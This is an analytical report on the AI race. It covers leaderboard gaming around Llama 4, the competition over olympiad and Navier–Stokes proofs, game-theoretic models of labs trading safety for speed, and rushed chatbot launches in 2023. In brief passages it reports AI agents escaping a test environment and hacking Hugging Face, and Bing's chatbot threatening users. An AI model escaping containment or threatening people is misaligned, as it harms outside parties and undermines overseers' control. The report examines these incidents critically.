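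Nvidia made a similar deal in March with Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. According to 卜 in *前OpenAI首席科学家获英伟达"重仓"，安全超级智能迎来算力飞跃* ("Nvidia bets heavily on OpenAI's former chief scientist"), that company released its first model in July. Another start-up, humans&, aims to build AI that helps people work together instead of replacing them. TheWhiteBox, a newsletter, reported that the start-up's founders came from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta and raised $480 million in their first round. Bezos is co-chief executive of Project Prometheus, which applies AI to manufacturing.

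### What a company gains from being thought right

The Information wrote that investors in SSI and Thinking Machines Lab must have been considering more than revenue forecasts, which did not yet exist. The founders' reputations made up for the lack of forecasts. Reputation also matters to recruits, because years spent on a failed method can damage a career.

Technical standing may also bring influence over regulation. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. That threshold makes sense if danger grows with scale, but if LeCun is right, it burdens companies whose models will never become general AI and could miss a smaller system built another way. In 2024 he opposed California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models, while Geoffrey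 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it focused on the largest models. Technology companies had also lobbied hard against it, so the veto is poor evidence of how much the scientific argument mattered.

Companies keep their training methods secret, so outsiders have to judge the methods by their results. The most persuasive demonstration is solving a problem that everyone already agreed was hard and whose answer anyone can check, such as a famous open question in mathematics. A popularity ranking is easier to enter and to manipulate.

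### Llama 4 and the LMArena leaderboard

The website LMArena ranks models by showing visitors two anonymous models' answers to the same question and asking which is better. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score that put one of them, Maverick, in second place. Meta got that score with an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one developers could download, which later ranked around 32nd. LMArena said that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from model providers. Meta denied training its models on test questions. LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had fudged the results a little, though by then he was running a competitor.

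Later that April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on LMArena before the release. A company that tests many variants and publishes only the best score benefits from luck. Even if all 27 were equally good, the top score would be expected to be about two standard deviations above their true level by chance. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights shared about 30%. Companies could use such data to train models that win more votes. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis and said that any developer could submit models for testing. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard.

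Meta's standing fell sharply. Within months it had paid about $14.3 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI, put Scale's chief executive in charge of its AI work, and offered extraordinary pay to researchers from rival companies. Its recruits included SSI's co-founder Daniel Gross. LeCun left before the end of the year. The main harm to safety was that people who used the ranking to learn how capable the new model was had seen results for a different model.

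### The 2025 mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students. On July 19, 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists had marked its answers. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score, which the olympiad's own graders had awarded.

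The companies argued about the two days between their announcements. Hassabis said Google had waited because the olympiad's board had asked AI companies to hold their results until experts had verified them and the students had enjoyed their success. OpenAI's Noam Brown said an organiser had asked the company to wait until after the closing ceremony, and it had done so. Other people involved with the contest said the request had been to wait a week. OpenAI had not entered the official marking arrangement, so it may never have received that request directly.

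The hurry affected verification and courtesy more than safety. OpenAI said it would not release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months. It had shown what its method could do without releasing the model, which suggests that a demonstration can sometimes reduce the pressure to release a model.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Fourteen months later, the companies were competing over mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for decades. By August 22, 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had a computer-checked proof about the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluids. They had used AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. On September 1, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million award each. OpenAI set a new internal model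 to work on all the open ones. Altman said that the rumour was about Anthropic's models and that "we were curious if ours could do it too" (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*).

The agents found a proof on September 5, after about 88 hours and several million dollars' worth of compute. Buckmaster and Alpöge had wanted more time to write up their own work, but they published on the night of September 7 because OpenAI had heard about it. Quanta Magazine reported that Buckmaster apologised for one of their three papers, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". OpenAI announced its result 12 hours after they published.

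Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI had taken up the pair's method after learning of their progress, and asked whether his private work in its coding tool had played a part. He also alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had wanted Alpöge left off the author list because he worked for Anthropic. OpenAI denied that its staff or agents had seen the work. It acknowledged that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products might have helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

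Scientific American reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, although Bubeck said that the company's Euler proof used a completely different one. The similarity is weak evidence of copying because both teams built on the published work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The rumour could also have helped OpenAI, because a company that hears that a problem has been solved knows it is worth spending millions of dollars on.

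People also disagreed about how much OpenAI had proved. In its proof, a fluid reaches infinite speed while a smooth outside force acts on it, which the prize rules allow. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett called this a controversial loophole. On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force, and Terence Tao described it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026).

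Many mathematicians objected to the contest itself. Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, mathematics' highest honour, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They complained that AI companies were using great problems as benchmarks and rushing to announce solutions, leaving no time to explain new ideas or credit earlier work. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week, according to *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Proofs and Prompts also published a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a Google DeepMind researcher, who argued that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed with new tools. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers declined to sign and explained why on his blog.

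### Haste and secrecy

The Navier–Stokes effort is the clearest case of a rival's rumoured success changing how a company used a powerful model. OpenAI began training the model on August 28. Four days later it began running large numbers of copies, including about 10,000 in the group that found the proof, and it switched them to a newer version partway through. In July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Running agents at this scale, on a model that nobody yet knew well, could have caused another such incident.

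OpenAI says that it monitored and isolated the agents throughout, as it does in all its tests of frontier models, and that they could read only a stored copy of the internet. No outside body has confirmed this, but no one has reported an escape. The rumour brought forward a large and potentially risky use of the model, but there is no evidence that it made OpenAI drop a safeguard. OpenAI also kept the model unreleased and said it was concentrating on understanding it.

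Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes early, even when a company isn't rushing. Outside researchers can test a model, however imperfectly, once it is on sale, but SSI plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence. That plan removes the pressure of release dates, but it also prevents this early testing. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that world-model companies, including AMI Labs, also disclose little about their progress. Demonstrations provide some of the missing information. For example, the public learned more about what OpenAI's unreleased model could do from the Navier–Stokes announcement.

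### Calling a rival's method a dead end

Someone who thinks language models will never become general AI, as LeCun does, has a reason to treat warnings about them as exaggerated. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said that the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents did not worry him, and he called Amodei "deluded". He blamed badly designed test environments: "Those agents are doing exactly what they’ve been asked to do."

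This is partly an engineering claim, and it may be correct. Forlini notes that an OpenAI safety researcher had also criticised AI companies' understanding of cybersecurity. But an agent that breaks into another company's computers does harm whether or not later models ever match human intelligence. If the incidents were easy to prevent, the companies' failure to prevent them is also concerning.

LeCun's technical views do not fully explain his lack of concern, since Sutskever shares his doubts about scaling but founded a company whose stated purpose is safety. Money could bias either side. LeCun says many people in AI safety have an agenda, but his own company raised its money by arguing that its rivals are using the wrong method. Amodei and Altman benefit if people believe their models are powerful enough to be dangerous, although LeCun calls warnings about that danger terrible marketing.

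Safety decisions that this kind of dismissal has changed are harder to find. LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist while it was releasing powerful models for anyone to download, and he defended the practice in public. But he did not run the Llama teams, and Meta had commercial reasons for open release, including weakening competitors that charged for access. AMI Labs has no product to hold back. LeCun's opposition to SB 1047 is a better example, since the bill would have imposed safety duties on companies using the method he rejects.

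### Believing that one's own method is safer

Several founders think general AI will be safer if they build it. LeCun wants his systems to plan within limits that engineers set in advance, which he considers easier to control than a language model's answers. Critics reply that nobody can list every harmful action, and that a capable planner may find one the limits do not cover. Musk argued when he launched xAI in 2023 that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would be safe because it would find humanity interesting. Anthropic similarly justifies staying at the frontier by arguing that it is better for safety-focused companies to be there than to leave the field to others.

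An invented example shows how this belief can lead careful people to hurry. A company thinks its own method carries a 5% risk of disaster and its rival's carries 20%, and the two are equally likely to finish first. By the company's estimate, the overall risk is 12.5%. If it cuts testing, its own risk rises to 8%, but its chance of finishing first rises to 75%. The overall risk falls to 11%, so cutting tests looks like the responsible choice. A rival with equal confidence in its own method makes the same calculation and also cuts its tests. The companies are again equally likely to finish first, but if each was right about its own method and wrong about the other's, the actual risk has risen from 5% to 8%.

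The founders' statements show that some of them believe the premise, but they don't show that the founders have cut tests because of it. A company that wanted to lead only for safety's sake would probably share its safety methods freely, so that a rival that overtook it could use them. SSI has published almost nothing, though it may not have a finished method to share and may fear that publishing safety research would reveal how its systems work.

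SSI is also the best test of whether a company can stay out of the race. Its founders promised in 2024 to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw the appeal of avoiding day-to-day market competition, but that he might release systems gradually, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it. Eight months later he accepted investment from Nvidia to scale up his research. SSI still has no product or announced release date, so Sutskever remains free from the demands of customers, as he wanted, but he now depends on a large investor for the compute he needs to show that his method works.

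## What do mathematical models of an AI race predict?

Economists and AI researchers have modeled the race to general AI as a game in which each company chooses how fast to go and its payoff depends on what its rivals choose. No such race has finished, so researchers have no past cases to fit the models to. They use the models to work out what companies would do given certain aims and risks, and which changes would lead companies to choose differently.

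### Two companies and one prize

In an invented example, two companies compete for a prize worth 100, which neither gets if there is a catastrophe. Each can be careful or fast. A company's payoff is its chance of winning, times the chance of no catastrophe, times 100. If both are careful, they have even odds and the risk of catastrophe is 5%. If only one is fast, it wins 80% of the time and the risk is 15%. If both are fast, the odds are even again but the risk is 25%. The company's payoff is then:

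| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Company is careful** | 47.5 | 17 |
| **Company is fast** | 68 | 37.5 |

Each company makes more money by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast, and each ends up with 37.5 instead of the 47.5 it would have had if neither did. Unlike the earlier example of a month's testing, this is a strict prisoner's dilemma counting only money.

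The dilemma disappears if speed adds too little to a company's chance of winning. If only one company is fast, its expected payoff is 85 times its chance of winning. That exceeds the 47.5 it would get if both were careful only when its chance is above about 56%. Below that, being careful also gives a higher payoff against a fast rival.

It also disappears if each company has enough of its own to lose. In the model so far, a company loses only the prize in a catastrophe. But a catastrophe could also destroy something else the company values, such as its existing business or its founders' lives. Before counting this extra loss, going fast always adds 20.5 to the company's payoff. It also raises the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, so being careful gives a higher payoff once a tenth of the extra loss exceeds 20.5. The loss therefore has to be more than 205, or about twice the prize.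 Harm to the public affects the company's choice only if the law holds the company responsible for it or the founders care about it.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes the idea that the prospect of a big enough disaster would restrain the race. It argues that a catastrophe that hits every player cancels out of each player's choice, leaving only the fear of coming second. The argument depends on whether a company's own haste changes the risk. In the example, haste adds ten percentage points, so a large loss is a deterrent. If a fast rival alone raised the risk to 25%, the company would face the same danger whether or not it hurried, and no loss would be large enough to slow it down.

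### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced a model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Lowering *s* by 0.1 raises a team's score as much as an extra 0.1 of capability would, but it also raises the probability of disaster by 0.1 if that team wins.

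The model also includes hostility between teams, which the paper calls enmity (*e*). A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. A team therefore does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a small amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth *s* × *e*. Against that, the team makes a disaster more likely by *ε* in the one case out of *n* (the number of teams) in which it wins. It stops trimming when the gain equals the cost, which gives

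*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

or full safety if the result is more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team would gain by changing its choice alone. With *μ* at 1 and full hostility, two teams choose half of full safety and the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. A higher *μ* makes the race safer, because when skill counts for more, cutting corners gains less.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *μ* is 2:

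| | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, half hostile | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, fully hostile | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, half hostile | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, fully hostile | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to have any chance of winning. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to move fast enough that the second team doesn't find it worthwhile to overtake it. The strongest team's level of safety equals the gap in capability between the two teams divided by *e*, so there is almost no safety when they are nearly level. On an index of model capability, OpenAI and Anthropic were level in November 2026.

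One exception is that more teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With *μ* at 5 and hostility at one half, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Another exception is that when both skill and hostility matter little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

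The teams in this model choose once and cannot react to each other. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, add that the model leaves out the incentives behind investment decisions. Their own model has two countries, not companies, each choosing between a normal and an accelerated programme. Cooperation becomes more stable when the countries think that the costs of acceleration exceed the advantage of being first. This resembles the condition about a company's own losses in the two-company example.

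Hostility is the part of the model that people can most easily change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a promise by every developer to give away part of any enormous profits. A company then loses less when a rival wins, because some of the rival's money goes to causes the company also values. Suppose companies pledge half of the prize and regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster. Under the paper's formula, effective hostility falls to 62.5% of its original level. A leader that is 0.25 ahead of a fully hostile rival would then choose a safety level of 0.40, up from 0.25.

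Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from a pledge to share very large future profits when the race is most dangerous. They propose that the pledge take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company gives up money alone. It may be hard to enforce, because a company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough not to pay. OpenAI made a similar promise about distant profits when it capped investors' returns, and the cap lasted six years.

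### The number of companies and their resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Resources devoted to speed improve a company's chance of building AGI first, while those devoted to safety lower the risk of doom but delay AGI. In the model, as the number of companies grows, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

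When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explained why in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work: "Because other firms are racing." A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

The two-company example works the same way if each company would itself lose 180 in a catastrophe. When both are fast, each expects to be 7.5 worse off than if nobody had built AGI. But a company that switched to being careful would expect to lose 10, and one that withdrew while its rival stayed fast, with the risk at 15%, would expect to lose 27. A founder could therefore sincerely warn that the race is a bad bet and still have a selfish reason to stay in it.

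Whether extra resources make AGI safer depends on the same critical number of companies. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. They also make it more dangerous when there are many companies, but can make it safer when there are few, because each company can do more safety work alongside its capability research. Limiting access to chips could therefore make AGI more dangerous when there are few companies. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. The model doesn't show whether the actual number of frontier companies is above or below the critical number.

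Fewer companies would also mean that fewer people control the technology, which is what Musk and Altman feared when they founded OpenAI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a new entrant can help if it is cautious. Their example is a public project that puts safety ahead of speed and encourages private companies to be more careful. Anthropic's argument for staying at the frontier similarly depends on it behaving differently from the other companies, because otherwise it only adds another competitor.

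### Companies that can watch each other

Real companies can see some of what their rivals do and respond to it. Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine the effects of this.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Catastrophe can come from developing more powerful technology, but not from using what already exists. Each company weighs the increase in profits from further progress against the risk of a catastrophe that would end them. If another month of work would raise all its future profits by 3% and carry a 2% chance of catastrophe, the company continues. Once the risk passes 3%, it would like to stop, provided its rival stops too.

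If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends without a treaty, because a company that stops knows its rival will see this and have no reason to continue. If they find out slowly, the company that stops first may fall far behind before its rival responds. Both may therefore race forever, which would make a catastrophe certain.

The outcome also depends on trust, because a company may suspect that its rival is the kind that never stops. The companies always race to disaster when trust is low, but two rational companies are very unlikely to do so when it is high. At levels in between, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh call transparency "double-edged" because with faster detection, each company loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. A modest improvement in detection can therefore do harm even though a larger one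 does good.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can also slow down, pause and start again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, *g*, below the companies' top speed of 1. Disaster is possible only while the leading company's capabilities are ahead of safety knowledge, and the risk may grow as the gap widens. Each company cares only about its profit, which its own progress raises at a rate *α* and a rival's progress lowers at a smaller rate, *β*.

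The outcome depends on the hazard, which is the rate at which disaster strikes once the companies race ahead of safety.

- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), companies that start level with safety cannot sustain a slowdown, because either would do better by racing.
- Between that and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, a company would slow down for a while even against a rival that always races, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

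In the paper's mid-range example, *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *g* is one half and the hazard is 0.9. If its rival always races, a company with a small lead earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profits by racing too, and 0.3396, or 1.5% less, by slowing down until the rival catches up. Two level companies that both kept pace with safety forever would earn 0.40 each. A company's best choice here depends on what it expects its rival to do, as in the weaker trap that Askell and colleagues described.

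In this range, two companies can sustain a slowdown if both will race from then on once either breaks away. Faster progress in safety makes the slowdown easier to sustain. So does greater patience, if the risk grows as development gets further ahead of safety. An AI company that needs to show investors rapid growth is impatient in this sense. A low hazard favours racing, so two companies that both thought the danger was small would race even if they were wrong.

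Secrecy weakens the threat of a rival's response. A company can develop a more powerful model internally and release it only later, so its rival learns of the change after a delay. OpenAI's mathematical results of 2025 and 2026, for example, both came from models it had not released. If safety advances at half of top speed and the delay is six months, a company that secretly races gains a lead of three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. In the middle range, pacing is sustainable only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from revealing internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside them.

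### The gap between racing and a common rule

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the problem with a model in which three companies decide how much of their compute to spend on capability research during a "takeoff period". The period begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company ruins all three. A company that speeds up therefore endangers its rivals' stakes as well as its own, but it considers only its own when choosing its speed. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

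One model calculates how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a company will accept it. It measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, companies accept a month's delay if it cuts cumulative hazard by 0.25 points, enough to make up for getting their money later. A racing company demands a cut of about 8.3 points, of which 0.25 is for the later money, 0.5 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest for the prize. In the model, finishing a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other raises a company's chance of winning from a third to 55%.

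Gan's main scenarios compare as follows:

| | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
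| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Requiring more safety work would still leave the risk high if companies kept racing. The scenarios in the table assume that each company uses 5% of its compute for safety. If every company had to use 25%, the racing companies would put all the rest into capability research and none into serving customers, and the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4.1%.

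These risk figures are judgements about a scenario, not estimates. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on research, then set the strength of the contest to a level at which they would choose to do so. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for companies to race this hard, but it cannot show that real companies do.

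The results change with the assumptions. If racing carries a 25% risk, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest explains 44% of the difference, down from 65%, averaged over two ways of doing the calculation. Surveys of AI researchers typically put the risk at only 5% to 10%. Gan argues that his figure should be higher than general forecasts because it assumes a takeoff at full speed. But if the risk from racing is below about 12%, the contest is no longer needed to explain the assumed speed, because impatience and the hazard externality would be enough to make companies exceed that speed.

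The 69-month figure also assumes that compute doubles every six months throughout. The companies would end with about 2,900 times their starting compute, so even 0.06% of it would exceed the amount they started with. Companies that barely improved their models for years would probably struggle to pay for that growth. The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because racing is still much more dangerous than a common rule when Gan doubles the length of the takeoff.

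### Disagreement about openness

The models seem to contradict each other about openness. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing rivals' capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous, but Fudenberg and Koh find that seeing rivals' progress usually makes restraint easier. Gan goes furthest, concluding that if every company published its capability findings at once, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule.

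The models involve different kinds of openness. In the 2013 model, teams learn who is ahead and then choose their safety level once, so the leader learns how little caution it can take without losing its lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies keep watching each other, so one can respond when another slows down or punish it for speeding up. In Gan's, companies share the research itself, so none can get ahead, and any risk that one takes to go faster speeds up all of them equally.

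A public ranking of models and the rumour that set off OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort are both closest to the first kind. An evaluator inside each company would provide the second kind, but only if it could report quickly and the companies were willing to slow down in return.

The third kind is the hardest to achieve. A company that publishes late keeps its lead until then, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to speed up again. Foreign companies would get the published findings too. Gan also treats catastrophe as a loss of control over AI, so the model leaves out the danger that someone deliberately uses published methods to do harm.

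### How rivals answer restraint

According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a company that convincingly commits to moving more cautiously should lead its competitors to slow down, which can leave all of them better off. Gan's model of three companies gives a less hopeful result. When one company cuts its research to the level a common rule would require, the other two reduce the share of compute they use for research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it applied to all three.

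An 18-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe would still be worth a great deal to the public. But by Gan's formulas, the company that brings it about reduces its own chance of winning the prize from a third to about 1%. A moderate cut in research lowers the risk less. If the company cuts its research to 10%, its rivals cut theirs to 46% and the risk is still 68%.

Rivals might even speed up. For small changes among evenly matched companies, Gan finds that this depends on how large the prize is compared with what a company would be worth without it. A rival whose odds have improved slows down if the prize is large, because it has much more to lose, and speeds up if the prize is small. With three companies, the dividing line is a prize worth three times the company's value without it, which is the ratio Gan assumed.

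In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company's response depends on its strategy and on what it can see. If the leader slows down, a rival that always races takes the lead, while a rival willing to pace catches up and then proceeds alongside it. In *Racing to Ruin*, if one company stops visibly and irreversibly, the other stops too once the risk is high enough. Restraint is therefore most likely to spread when rivals can verify it, believe it will last and are worried about the danger themselves, and an announcement that a company can withdraw a month later meets none of these conditions.

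### Why companies might want common rules

In the two-company example, each company would gain 10 from a rule that forced both to be careful, and neither can get that 10 alone. A company that cares only about money could therefore sincerely ask the government to regulate it. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that companies may support regulation because "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety". This incentive also explains how a founder can call for stronger rules while spending billions of dollars to go faster.

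A company might also want rules that keep new competitors out. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. The models show that a company could want rules to relieve competitive pressure instead, but they cannot show which motive a particular company has. The details of the rule it supports are better evidence. For example, a limit on speed that bound the leading companies most tightly would relieve the pressure on them without shutting anyone out.

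A safety rule does not always help. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who imitate whichever strategy has done best. An unsafe developer works *s* times as fast as a safe one but suffers a disaster with probability *p*. In a short race, the developers as a group do better by being safe if *p* is more than 1 − 1/*s*, but they become safe without a rule only if *p* is more than 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, those thresholds are 33% and 78%. A safety rule helps when *p* is between them, has no effect above 78%, and may make the developers worse off below 33%.

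Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average benefit to the developers in the race. A 30% chance of disaster can be acceptable by that standard, though people outside the race might reasonably disagree. If the model included their losses, a rule would be worthwhile at much lower levels of risk.

Gan predicts that the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 won't slow the race, because it doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. A rule that did limit speed would also have to be enforced, because a company that secretly sped up while its rivals complied would still improve its chance of winning.

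## What evidence shows that rivalry has hurried releases or cut safety testing?

Models of the race show how competition could lead companies to cut safety, but not whether it has. Nobody can observe what a company would have done without rivals. The evidence comes instead from experiments in which people play a simplified race, and from employees' accounts and internal documents gathered by journalists. A case is good evidence that a rival made a company hurry if people who were there attribute its haste to the rival, or if the company changed its practice soon after the rival acted. Haste at a competitive time is weaker evidence, because something else may explain it.

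### An experiment with 338 players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them to run imaginary companies developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, knowing what the other had done so far. Choosing Safe moved a player forward one step, while choosing Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned them 1.4 more points that round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

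Choosing Unsafe also risked a setback that would wipe out the player's points. This risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who chose Unsafe in every round, and half that for a player who chose it in half the rounds. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback.

Under these rules, a player who made the same choice in every round would earn the following number of points on average:

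| Player | Rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, always choosing Unsafe gives a higher payoff than always choosing Safe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, Safe gives a higher payoff against a Safe rival, and Unsafe does against an Unsafe one. These two cases are the weaker kind of trap that Askell and colleagues described.

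The researchers had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people who took more risks in a separate test would choose it more often. The data supported neither prediction, so the researchers looked for other patterns in the choices of the 338 players they analysed.

The clearest pattern was that players followed their rivals' choices. Among players who were level and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often, which is the finding in the paper's title, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant by the usual standard,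 and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again fell slightly the further behind they were.

The rules of the game may also explain part of this result. A player too far behind to catch up could choose Unsafe and collect the extra 1.4 points a round without risk, because setbacks affected only players who won or tied. But a real company's model can cause an accident whether or not the company is winning.

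Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the results can't show that competition itself made people less careful. The volunteers also had no regulators or reputation to worry about, and a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, while an AI accident could hurt many other people. The tendency to copy a rival probably carries over best to companies, since they also watch their competitors. The evidence that those who fall behind take more risks is suggestive at most, and OpenAI was not obviously behind anyone in the best-documented case of shortened testing.

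### The chatbots of early 2023

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google had kept its own chatbot, LaMDA, from the general public, partly because it worried about false and offensive answers. After ChatGPT's success, Google's managers declared a "code red". In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to speed up its product reviews and "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

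Google announced its new chatbot, Bard, on February 6, a day before Microsoft presented its own, and opened it to the public in March. Bloomberg reported that one employee who tried Bard before its release called it "a pathological liar" and another asked the company not to launch it. The New York Times reported that two reviewers recommended against the release, and that Jen Gennai, who oversaw such reviews, removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and had added risks to the document. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment.

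Google's response to ChatGPT is good evidence that a rival changed a company's safety decisions. Google had held back one chatbot, but it released another, Bard, within four months of ChatGPT's release, and in its own presentation it linked faster reviews to the new competition. People can disagree about whether the change was a mistake. Google may have been too cautious before, and the limited release let it find some of Bard's faults while fewer people were using it.

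Microsoft saw a chance to take search customers from Google. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented a chatbot for the Bing search engine on February 7, 2023, and said that "the race starts today". Microsoft had already tested a version in India, where some users complained that it was rude. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had run those tests without approval from a safety board that it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. Within days of the launch, the chatbot was sending threats to some users and declarations of love to others, and Microsoft limited the length of conversations.

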